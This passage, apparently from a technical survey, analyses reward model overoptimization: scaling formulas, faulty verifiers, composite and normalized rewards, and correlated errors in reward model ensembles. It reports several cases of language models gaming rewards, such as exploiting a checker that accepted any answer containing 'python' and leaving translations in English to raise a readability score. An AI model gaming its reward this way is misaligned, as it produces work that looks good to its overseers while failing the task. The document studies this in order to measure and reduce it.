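They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The gold reward peaks at d = a/2b under this formula and then declines, while the estimated reward kept rising in the experiments.

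One prompt in their appendix is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The highest-scoring of 10 responses answered that it was a sponge, with an estimated reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 responses described a tornado, with an estimated reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. Results for single prompts are erratic, though, and the highest-scoring of 30,000 responses was a sensible answer about potholes. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

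The term a·d is the straight line from the derivation. Gao and colleagues interpret it similarly, attributing the difference between its slope and the slope of the estimated reward to selection for noise. Nothing in the derivation corresponds to b. The match is looser for reinforcement learning, because the fitted curve is infinitely steep at d = 0, where Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold.

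Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their gold reward declined later and more gently. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for all sizes. According to the derivation, this would mean that larger reward models had as much uncorrelated error as small ones, which is hard to believe. More likely, the curve doesn't measure the initial slope well because it fails near zero.

More training data also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple law for how much. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between estimated and gold reward.

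As the derivation predicts, changing β affected the gold reward only through how far the policy moved, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement. The derivation doesn't predict this difference because it assumes an optimizer that moves no further than it needs to, whereas real training also changes a model in ways unrelated to the reward.

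A gold reward model stands in for human judgment, and its errors may resemble those of the models trained on its labels. Lambert's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes a variant that starts from human comparisons. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic split the comparisons in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimized against one model and used the other as a check. But if people's choices are biased, both halves contain the same bias.

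### Why the straight line doesn't turn down

As with best-of-n selection, uncorrelated error alone can't produce a peak, because β determines how far the policy moves but not in which direction.

It follows that the chance of ending up below the reference policy should be the same at every distance. Banerjee and colleagues measured this chance for two language models trained by reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model in place of the true reward. As they relaxed the limit on KL divergence from 0.5 to 8, the chance rose from 16% to 38% for Pythia-1.4B and from 28% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The direction of training must therefore get worse with distance, for example because the policy reaches responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

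Uneven data can produce a bad outcome even in a tiny example. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, consider three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The data compare the good response with one bad response 1,000 times and with the other only once. The single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the bad response. If it does, a reward model that fits the data perfectly gives that response an infinitely high score, and full optimization always picks it. The true reward is then zero, whereas choosing at random would average one third. With so few responses, errors that are unrelated to the true rewards on average can still be strongly related to them in a particular dataset.

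If errors and true rewards have covariance C, the true gain becomes (V_r + C)/β. When C is below −V_r, the true reward falls from the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) may describe such a case. A small model trained on legal questions learned to write longer answers with more citations and legal jargon. The estimated reward rose, but on 320 held-out questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right.

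Accuracy in that study fell from 50% to 33% on 84 questions at the earliest checkpoints, while the recorded KL divergence stayed below 0.01. A divergence that small, if measured over whole responses, can change the probability of a correct answer by at most seven percentage points. The recorded figure is therefore more likely an average per token (a word or part of a word), though some of the fall may be chance. The study is good evidence of harm but weak evidence that the harm occurred very close to the reference policy.

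A rise followed by a fall in the true reward is only one possibility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions for a turning point, which also allow the true reward to fall and then rise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that it can also improve steadily or decline immediately, and concludes that an imperfect reward model doesn't by itself determine which pattern occurs.

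### More data and fresh data

Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with current models and focused on the amount of data. Their gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels had 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward reached by optimizing against each reward model.

This peak grew very slowly, roughly in proportion to √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only 40%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were noiseless, and about 95% when noise flipped a third of them. It fit clearly better than formulas based on M or √M, but better than log M only for the two larger reward models without noise, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth.

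Their theory attributes the slowness to the limited number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, and the best of a limited number of normal draws improves only slowly as the number grows. In the theory, the true reward therefore stops rising once the KL divergence exceeds about log M, so they recommend increasing the KL limit with the logarithm of the amount of data. Investors, by contrast, have data on every asset they consider, and doubling the data halves the loss from estimating expected returns.

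New comparisons may help more if people judge responses from the current trained model. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b·d·log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to two would therefore add as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and the extra rounds would not change the loss from uncorrelated noise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining on new feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each time.

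### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods fit the language model to people's comparisons without training a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), rearranges the exact solution for π* so that β · log(π/π_ref) serves as the estimated reward. This estimate still has errors, as a separate reward model's would.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summarizing online posts, with GPT-4 judging quality. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well. A quadratic in √KL, the form that Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n selection,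 also fitted them well, so the data don't show which formula is right.

With weak penalties, the models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer summaries didn't remove the problem.

### Rewards from programs

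Much current training uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code and returns 1 or 0. These checks make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of such errors. If a program accepts a fraction f⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a fraction f⁻ of right ones, and its errors are otherwise random, they show that the learning signal shrinks by the factor

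J = 1 − f⁺ − f⁻.

The small-departure derivation gives the same factor, with a true gain of J · V_r/β. Here errors must be negatively correlated with the true reward, because a program can only overrate wrong answers and underrate right ones. If it misgrades 10% of each, the true gain is 80% of what it would be without errors.

Random errors turn out to be fairly harmless, though not for every model. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi cite, the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, which gives a J of only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 76% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped.

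The direction of the errors also matters. At the same J, wrongly accepting answers does more damage than wrongly rejecting them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compared faulty checkers with an exact one and found that damage grew 2.3 times as steeply with selection error for checkers that accepted too much.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. In one of the surveyed experiments, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Another checker accepted a trigger only half the time, and the model didn't learn to exploit it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when a checker's reward rises while correctness falls, and proves that wrongly accepted answers generally can't be detected from the information available during training.

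Researchers still disagree about where this behaviour comes from. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) contrasts the view that models merely inherit it from earlier training with the view that reward training amplifies it. The derivation adjusts each response separately, but the paper points out that a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so rewarding an error on one prompt can make similar errors more likely on others.

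## What goes wrong when several imperfect reward models are traded off?

A composite reward contains the errors of all its parts. If one reward model is noisier than the others, more of the estimated gain on its objective is error, so the objective seems to improve more than it does. This can distort training and mislead the person who sets the weights. Composite rewards can also fail when every part is accurate, because training makes whichever gains are easiest. Most of the published evidence concerns failures of this second kind.

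### When one objective is noisier than another

The small-departure derivation extends directly to a composite reward w₁r̂₁ + … + w_J r̂_J. Training changes each response's probability in proportion to its composite score, so the estimated gain on objective j is the covariance of the composite reward with r̂_j, divided by β. If all the true rewards and errors are independent of one another, only objective j's own term contributes. Writing V_r and V_e for that objective's variances, this gives

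- an estimated gain of w_j(V_r + V_e)/β,
- a true gain of w_j V_r/β.

These formulas and the calculations below that use them are derivations, not published findings. For any weight, the true gain is V_r/(V_r + V_e) times the estimated gain, as with a single reward model.

Suppose a developer trains a language model with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each given a weight of 1. Responses differ a lot in helpfulness, which the first model measures well, and less in harmlessness, which the second measures badly.

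| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true reward, V_r | 1 | 0.25 |
| Variance of error, V_e | 0.25 | 1 |
| Estimated gain | 1.25/β | 1.25/β |
| True gain | 1/β | 0.25/β |

The developer would see equal progress on both objectives, but 80% of the gain in helpfulness is real, compared with only 20% of the gain in harmlessness. The harmlessness model's errors also account for 40% of the KL divergence. Best-of-sixteen selection has the same problem. The selected response's two scores average 1.40 each, while its true rewards average 1.12 for helpfulness and 0.28 for harmlessness.

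The result can be worse if the objectives conflict. If the true rewards have a covariance of −0.3 (a correlation of −0.6) and everything else stays the same, both estimated gains are 0.95/β. True helpfulness rises by 0.7/β, but true harmlessness falls by 0.05/β, even though its estimate rises as much as the estimate for helpfulness. The conflict cancels some of the true variation in the composite reward but none of the error, so error's share of the variance rises from 50% to 66%. Similarly, the true returns of the two nearly identical stocks cancelled in the difference between them, leaving only error.

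Experiments with image generators come close to testing this. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, used four reward models that predicted people's preferences with accuracies of 60% to 88%. When they trained a generator against the least accurate model alone, that model's score rose by 7.3% in 400 steps, while the scores from two models of human preference fell by 2.8% and 4.4%. But the score from another accurate model, which like the weak one measures how well the image matches the text, rose by 6.2%. Part of the gain may therefore have been a real improvement at the expense of other qualities.

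Ba and colleagues drop a weak reward model when a vision-language model detects early signs that the images are getting worse. A developer can't do this if the noisiest reward model is the only measure of harmlessness. Training several harmlessness models and averaging their scores might cancel some of the error, however.

### Choosing weights from an overstated frontier

Developers seldom know the right weights in advance, but they can train with several sets of weights, compare the gains on each objective, and choose a point on the frontier, where no objective can improve without a loss on another. The table shows this frontier for the helpfulness and harmlessness example with independent rewards. Every row has a KL divergence of 0.31, the value that equal weights of 1 produce when β = 2.

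| Weights, helpfulness : harmlessness | Estimated gains | True gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0 | 0.88 and 0 | 0.71 and 0 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.79 and 0.40 | 0.63 and 0.08 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.63 and 0.63 | 0.50 and 0.13 |
| 1 : 2 | 0.40 and 0.79 | 0.32 and 0.16 |
| 0 : 1 | 0 and 0.88 | 0 and 0.18 |

Near equal weights, each extra point of estimated harmlessness requires giving up about one point of estimated helpfulness. In true rewards, each extra point of harmlessness requires giving up about four points of helpfulness. A designer who wants the largest total would choose equal weights over helpfulness alone, because the estimated totals are 1.25 and 0.88. But the true totals are 0.63 for equal weights and 0.71 for helpfulness alone. Shrinkage can adjust the weights for such differences in noise between the reward models, if the designer can estimate them.

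Training selects responses partly for the errors in their scores, and the designer then selects a second time by using those scores to compare sets of weights. The estimated total is 1.25 times the true total when only helpfulness counts and five times the true total when only harmlessness counts, so the comparison favours harmlessness, the noisier objective.

Scoring the trained models with people or a separate reward model helps to the extent that the errors in the new scores are unrelated to those of the original reward models. But picking the model that scores best is still subject to the optimizer's curse.

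Changing the weights may not steer training as intended, either. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained two language models to turn written descriptions into diagrams of business processes. Automated metrics scored the diagrams for syntax, readability and faithfulness to the description. When they tripled the weight on syntax, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.66 on syntax, compared with 0.93 under equal weights. The same change made almost no difference to Qwen 2.5 14B, and tripling the weight on readability raised Qwen's readability score from 0.92 to 0.95.

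In the derivation with independent rewards, raising an objective's weight always increases the gain on that objective, so the Llama result points to a failure of training. Rombach and colleagues describe a collapse into a narrow, low-quality mode, and recommend equal weights as the safest default. The evidence for that default is shaky, because two mathematically equivalent implementations of equal weighting gave syntax scores of 0.84 and 0.66 when Llama started without fine-tuning on the task. These scores also exclude invalid diagrams, which were far more common under one implementation than the other.

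Developers can also choose the wrong reward models. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers tasks with two requirements, such as the right format and the right answer. A developer tests the format scorer by checking how often it ranks successful responses above failures. As the language model masters the format, nearly all its remaining failures are well-formatted wrong answers, which even a perfect format scorer can't tell from successes. If a share q of the failures have the right format, the perfect scorer ranks a success above a failure with probability 1 − q/2, counting ties as half. On school mathematics problems, its result on this test fell from 0.92 to 0.52 as the language model improved.

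When scorers are tested on overall success, one that measures its own requirement less accurately can look better because it also responds to signs of the other requirement. In a test on texts labelled for emotion, a specialized scorer did better than a blended one on its own requirement (0.68 against 0.57) but worse on overall success (0.44 against 0.68). Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each scorer on failures of the requirement it is meant to measure.

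### Cheap gains from accurate rewards

Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with equally weighted rewards for answering correctly, using the required format and staying within a length limit. Between training steps 35 and 40, the sum of the three rewards rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2, as the model learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were usually wrong.

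All three rewards were valid, so the model wasn't exploiting estimation error. A short, well-formatted wrong answer met two of the three requirements. A correct answer that met the other requirements would have earned all three points, so the sum didn't favour wrong answers. Format and length were easier to learn than correctness, and once most responses were wrong, the model had few correct ones to learn from.

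A developer can detect easy gains by watching each reward separately, as the fall in the accuracy reward shows. This doesn't reveal estimation error, because an objective's score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the weights during training. Their method gives more weight to rewards that lag behind the others, fluctuate or stop improving. These are Qwen's average scores, out of 100, on three sets of mathematics problems:

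| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counting double | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Training with fixed weights left the model worse at mathematics than before, even when accuracy counted double. For this model, adaptive weights did better on the goal the researchers cared about most, but gave a lower average over the three scores than equal weights did, 66.8 against 75.4.

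Adding up the rewards doesn't explain the whole collapse, because the training algorithm also mattered. The runs in the table used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group, fixed equal weights gave an accuracy of 54.3.

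Yuan and colleagues also tested learned rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, all from one reward model. These scores tended to rise together, and adaptive weights improved their average only from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama. The same reward model scored the final responses, so we can't tell how much of any gain was error. The adaptive rule gives more weight to rewards that fluctuate, and noise can make a reward fluctuate, so the rule could make matters worse when some reward models are noisier than others.

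Another remedy is to give the easy rewards only when the answer is correct. In *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Cutting the weight of the length reward to three quarters or a half barely changed how often responses were too long. When they gave the length reward only to correct answers, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

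*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a small model learned to answer questions by searching. Its five-part reward included correctness, use of evidence and efficient searching. The training score kept rising, but the share of held-out questions the model answered exactly right fell from about 27% at step 500 to 20% at step 1,000. Verma argues that changing the weights only moves the exploit, because a sum rewards each part separately. The solution was to multiply the secondary rewards by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises smoothly as the answer improves.

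Verma warns that this method fails when the model almost never gets an answer right, since the secondary rewards then almost disappear. The method also makes the whole reward depend on the correctness score. That is reasonable when a program checks the answer, but if a noisy learned model provides the score, its errors also affect when the other rewards count.

### Constraints instead of fixed weights

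Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) conducted what they believed was the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured overlap with the words of a reference reply, and the other whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic metrics as a stand-in for true quality.

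When they trained on either reward alone, quality rose and then fell. They called the reward value where quality peaked that reward's proxy point. They then fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards. The surface peaked at a different pair of values from the two separate proxy points, which they attributed to the correlation between the rewards. Each run used to fit the surface had optimized only one reward, so the joint peak was a prediction, but it gave better targets for training than the separate proxy points.

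Their method replaces fixed weights with constraints. It keeps the language model as close as possible to the reference policy while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm raises during training while the reward is below its proxy point and lowers once the reward passes it. In the most successful version, the weight can become negative and push the reward back down.

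Two versions of this method gave better final quality than training with fixed weights, even though the researchers used ten trial runs to choose those weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The best version also held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower reduced quality. A third constrained version, which maximized the rewards but capped them at the same targets, did less well, probably because its training was unstable.

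The method limits how far training can exploit each reward model, but the developer needs some measure of true quality to set the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they tested only two rewards in one setting. The theory behind their algorithm guarantees good behaviour only for the average of the policies produced during training, and only under simplified conditions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the missing guarantee for the final policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a single learned reward model and changed how it limits the weights, because the weights had been adjusting too slowly.

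Constraints also suit harmlessness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which trains a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, then maximizes helpfulness while keeping average cost below a limit. A later method replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence guarantee.

However, a limit on estimated harm does not guarantee the same limit on true harm. In the helpfulness and harmlessness example, a constraint requiring an estimated harmlessness gain of 0.5 would secure a true gain of only 0.1. With constraints, the designer doesn't have to choose weights but still has to allow for error when setting the limits.

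### Does normalizing each reward help?

Normalization is meant to stop the reward with the largest spread from dominating the sum. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between each one and GRPO's training signal equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. The paper's method divides each reward by its standard deviation within the group before adding, which makes both correlations 0.71.

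In a test of this on translation into Japanese, the rewards were a learned measure of accuracy and a readability score. Plain GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model earned a readability score of 0.99 by leaving the text in English. A separate judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 36% of the time. With normalization, the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time, and neither reward fell.

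GDPO, the method of Liu, Dong and colleagues, also normalizes each reward within its group, then rescales the total over the whole training batch. They designed it to keep distinctions that GRPO loses. If one of two responses earns no rewards, GRPO produces the same training signal whether the other earns one reward or two, while GDPO produces a signal twice as strong when the other earns two.

In their tests, GDPO usually did better than GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME problems was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after training with GRPO, and 29.4% after training with GDPO. When Yuan and colleagues used fixed equal weights, average accuracy was also higher with GDPO (52.5) than with GRPO (37.5), but both were below the untrained model's 55.9.

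Normalization can also reduce noise. Ichihara and colleagues simulated a choice among 50 options with three rewards that all depended on the same true value but had noise with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Part of the first reward was also subtracted from the second. The normalized method found good options faster. Calculated from their set-up, the signal-to-noise ratio of the summed reward (in standard deviations) is about 0.3 without normalization and 2.3 with it. The most precise reward alone would have a ratio of 10, so the normalized sum is still much noisier than it needs to be.

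Normalization worked well here because the noisiest reward also had the largest spread. In the helpfulness and harmlessness example, both reward models have a total variance of 1.25, so normalization leaves their relative weights unchanged. The next table varies the scale of the harmlessness reward, with error always making up 80% of its variance. Helpfulness keeps its original variances, and all parts are independent.

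| Harmlessness: V_r and V_e | Error in the plain sum | Error in the normalized sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.2 | 30% | 50% |
| 0.25 and 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 and 4 | 68% | 50% |

The percentages are shares of the sum's variance. Normalization reduces error when the noisier reward has the larger spread and increases it when the noisier reward has the smaller spread. Dividing each reward by its total standard deviation doesn't separate signal from noise, so a reward that is mostly noise gets the same influence as one that is mostly signal.

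Normalizing within each prompt's group creates a further problem, because true scores vary more for some prompts than for others. If someone asks for a soup recipe, all the responses may be equally harmless. Suppose their harmlessness scores differ only by error, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while their helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1. The harmlessness errors then make up 0.25% of the variance in a plain sum, but half of it after normalization.

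*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for a single reward. When GRPO divides by the reward's standard deviation, the minimum noise in the training update grows in inverse proportion to the reward's variance, other things being equal. Plain sums can have the same problem. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that when two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may hardly vary, and GRPO then divides by a number close to zero. GDPO avoids this cancellation, but when a reward is almost constant within a group, only the small constant added to prevent division by zero limits its effect.

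*CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a normalization that accounts for correlations between rewards. When added to GDPO, it multiplies the whole training signal by one number, so it doesn't change the balance between precise and noisy rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues tested GDPO with rewards computed by programs. If every response in a group has the right format, their format scores are exactly equal and add nothing to the training signal. A learned reward model will rarely give several different responses exactly the same score, so there is nearly always some error to magnify. Dividing by a standard deviation measured over many prompts would avoid magnifying the errors on the soup recipe, but it wouldn't distinguish a noisy reward model from a precise one.

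## How much error does combining reward models remove?

A developer can train several reward models to measure the same quality, such as harmlessness, and average their scores. Researchers call such a group an ensemble. Averaging reduces errors that differ from model to model but not shared errors, which all the models make. In the measurements below, averaging four to twenty models reduced error only about as much as averaging one and a half to two and a half models with independent errors would.

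Averaging reward models can reduce the error that comes from randomness in training. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, so only this randomness could make their scores differ. The ten models gave widely varying scores to one answer about who created Superman.

### Averaging correlated errors

Suppose J reward models estimate the same true reward r, so that model j gives the score r̂_j = r + e_j. Each error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The variance of the average error ē is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

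Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²]/J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of models,

J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ).

This is the number of models with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. It approaches 1/ρ as J grows. With ρ = 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and adding more models can never raise that number above 2.

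| Correlation of errors | 2 models | 5 models | 10 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 3.08 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.33 |

In the earlier example with helpfulness and harmlessness, only 20% of the estimated gain in harmlessness was real. Averaging five equally noisy harmlessness models would raise that share to 56% if their errors were independent, but only to 29% if ρ were 0.5. With ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would raise it to only 33%.

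The variance of an equally weighted stock portfolio follows the same formula, with returns in place of errors. If every stock has a volatility of 30% and the average correlation is 0.25, a portfolio of 20 stocks has a volatility of 16%, and adding more stocks cannot bring it below 15%. The remaining 15% is market risk, which comes from events such as recessions that affect nearly all stocks at once. Investors can measure market risk because they observe the returns, and they generally expect a higher return for bearing it. A developer gets nothing in exchange for shared error and may not know its size without observing the true reward.

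### Disagreement and shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains why reward models can agree and still be wrong. We can write model j's error as e_j = c + u_j, where c is the error all the models share and u_j is the model's own error, independent of the others. Averaging J models divides the variance of their own errors by J but leaves c unchanged. Disagreement among the models also depends only on their own errors, because c cancels when we subtract the average score from each model's score.

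If we measure disagreement by the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, its expected value is

σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

This assumes that no model systematically scores responses to a given prompt higher than the other models do. Such differences would increase the disagreement between models without changing which response scores highest.

Expected disagreement and the variance of the average error add up to σ². Among groups of equally accurate models, the groups that disagree least therefore have the highest variance in their average error. With σ² = 1, five models with independent errors have an expected disagreement of 0.80, and the variance of their average error is 0.20. If the errors have a correlation ρ of 0.9, the expected disagreement is 0.08 and the variance is 0.92.

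No other calculation on the scores can reveal the shared error either. Afrin and Shihab's proof takes one line. Choose any function h of the responses that averages zero. Then

r̂_j = r + e_j = (r + h) + (e_j − h).

If the true reward were r + h and every model's error were e_j − h, the scores would be the same, and so would their disagreement and anything else computed from them. But the average error would differ by h.

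Suppose five reward models all give an extra half point to answers written as lists. People may find lists half a point better, or all five models may overrate them. The scores are the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the developer needs information from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgments, or an assumption about what shared errors look like.

### A bound on overstatement

Afrin and Shihab also prove a bound on the winner's overstatement when best-of-n selection uses the average score. They assume that the average error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Apart from any constant error that affects all responses to the prompt equally, the winner's expected overstatement is then at most

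√(2v log n).

The proof starts from the fact that the winner's error can't exceed the largest error among the n candidates. Call that largest error M. For any positive λ, e^(λM) is at most the sum of e^(λē) over the candidates, and each term of that sum averages at most e^(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms gives

λ · E[M] ≤ log n + λ²v/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that minimizes the right side gives the bound. By a similar argument, the regret, which is the true reward lost by not picking the truly best candidate, is at most twice this bound.

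The bound grows slowly with n, rising by 41% when the number of candidates goes from 16 to 256. For large n the KL divergence of best-of-n selection is close to log n, so the bound grows roughly in proportion to √KL, as the estimated gain does in the small-departure derivation.

The next table applies these results to the earlier example of choosing the best of sixteen responses, under the same normal assumptions.

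| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Variance of average error | Winner's expected true reward | Winner's expected overstatement | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.84 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 | 1.05 |

With ρ = 0.5, using five models instead of one cuts the overstatement by a third but raises the true reward by only 12%. In every row, the bound is at least about twice the actual overstatement. Afrin and Shihab found similarly loose bounds in simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and n, where overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound and regret never exceeded 12% of its bound.

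The assumption about tails matters more than this slack. A few responses with enormous errors could break the bound even if the variance were small. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that react to earlier scores, as long as the errors of each new response still meet the assumption given everything before it. They warn that repeated training can violate the assumption by moving the policy towards responses that the reward models score inaccurately. The bound is therefore a better guide to best-of-n selection than to reinforcement learning.

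### Measuring shared error from outside

To measure shared error, researchers need another estimate of the true reward, often the score of a larger reward model. This estimate has its own error, η, with variance τ², so subtracting the estimate from each model's score gives e_j − η instead of the model's actual error, e_j. Because −η appears in every model's measured error, it adds τ² to every entry of the error covariance matrix and can't be distinguished from error that the models really share.

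Two outside measures can solve this problem. If their errors η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors, then

Cov(e_j − η₁, e_k − η₂) = Cov(e_j, e_k).

Using one measure for the first model and the other for the second removes the noise of both measures from the estimate. Afrin and Shihab tested this on simulated errors of four models with ρ = 0.5, where the average of the four errors had a true variance of 0.625. With τ² = 1, the estimated variance was 1.626 with one measure and 0.623 with two. In this example, the noise from a single measure would lower the apparent effective number of models from 1.6 to 1.2.

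The independence assumption is hard to meet with real models. If the outside measure makes the same mistakes as the ensemble, subtracting it cancels the shared error, and the ensemble's models look more independent than they are. Afrin and Shihab compared reward models from the Llama and Mistral families as candidate outside measures. The rank correlation between the two was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Two measures that equalled the true reward plus independent noise would correlate positively, so at least one of these was a poor measure on the open-ended prompts.

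Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing measures that work in different ways, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge. They tried this on the mathematics problems, using 80 pairs of responses to calculate a guaranteed limit on overstatement. The limit was no tighter than the one implied by the range of the scores, because the allowance for sampling error (0.61) was far larger than the typical estimated variance (0.017). They calculate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs. So far, only simulations support the two-measure correction.

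### How alike are the errors of real models?

Afrin and Shihab also audited real reward models. They combined two DeBERTa models with one based on Gemma and one based on Mistral, and used a Llama-based reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The four models were equivalent to 1.56 models with independent errors on responses from one small language model, and 1.49 on responses from another. The formula gives error correlations of about 0.52 and 0.56 for these figures. The true effective numbers could be higher or lower, because the audit relied on a single stand-in for the true reward.

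On 200 test prompts with 32 candidates each, combining four reward models instead of using one lowered the winner's overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. The single reward model was always the same one, so these differences partly reflect which models were added to it.

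A second test avoided this problem by trying every combination of five reward models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Averaging all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The average still picked a correct answer from 32 candidates for only 10% of the test problems, although about 40% of all the problems had at least one correct candidate. No other weighting was reliably better than the plain average.

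Judges seem to have similarly correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. By the formula, no number of such judges would count as more than about 2.6. The first five counted for 90% as much as all nine. On two related datasets, the nine counted as 2.35 and 2.48. When they chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what reward models do, they counted as 1.99.

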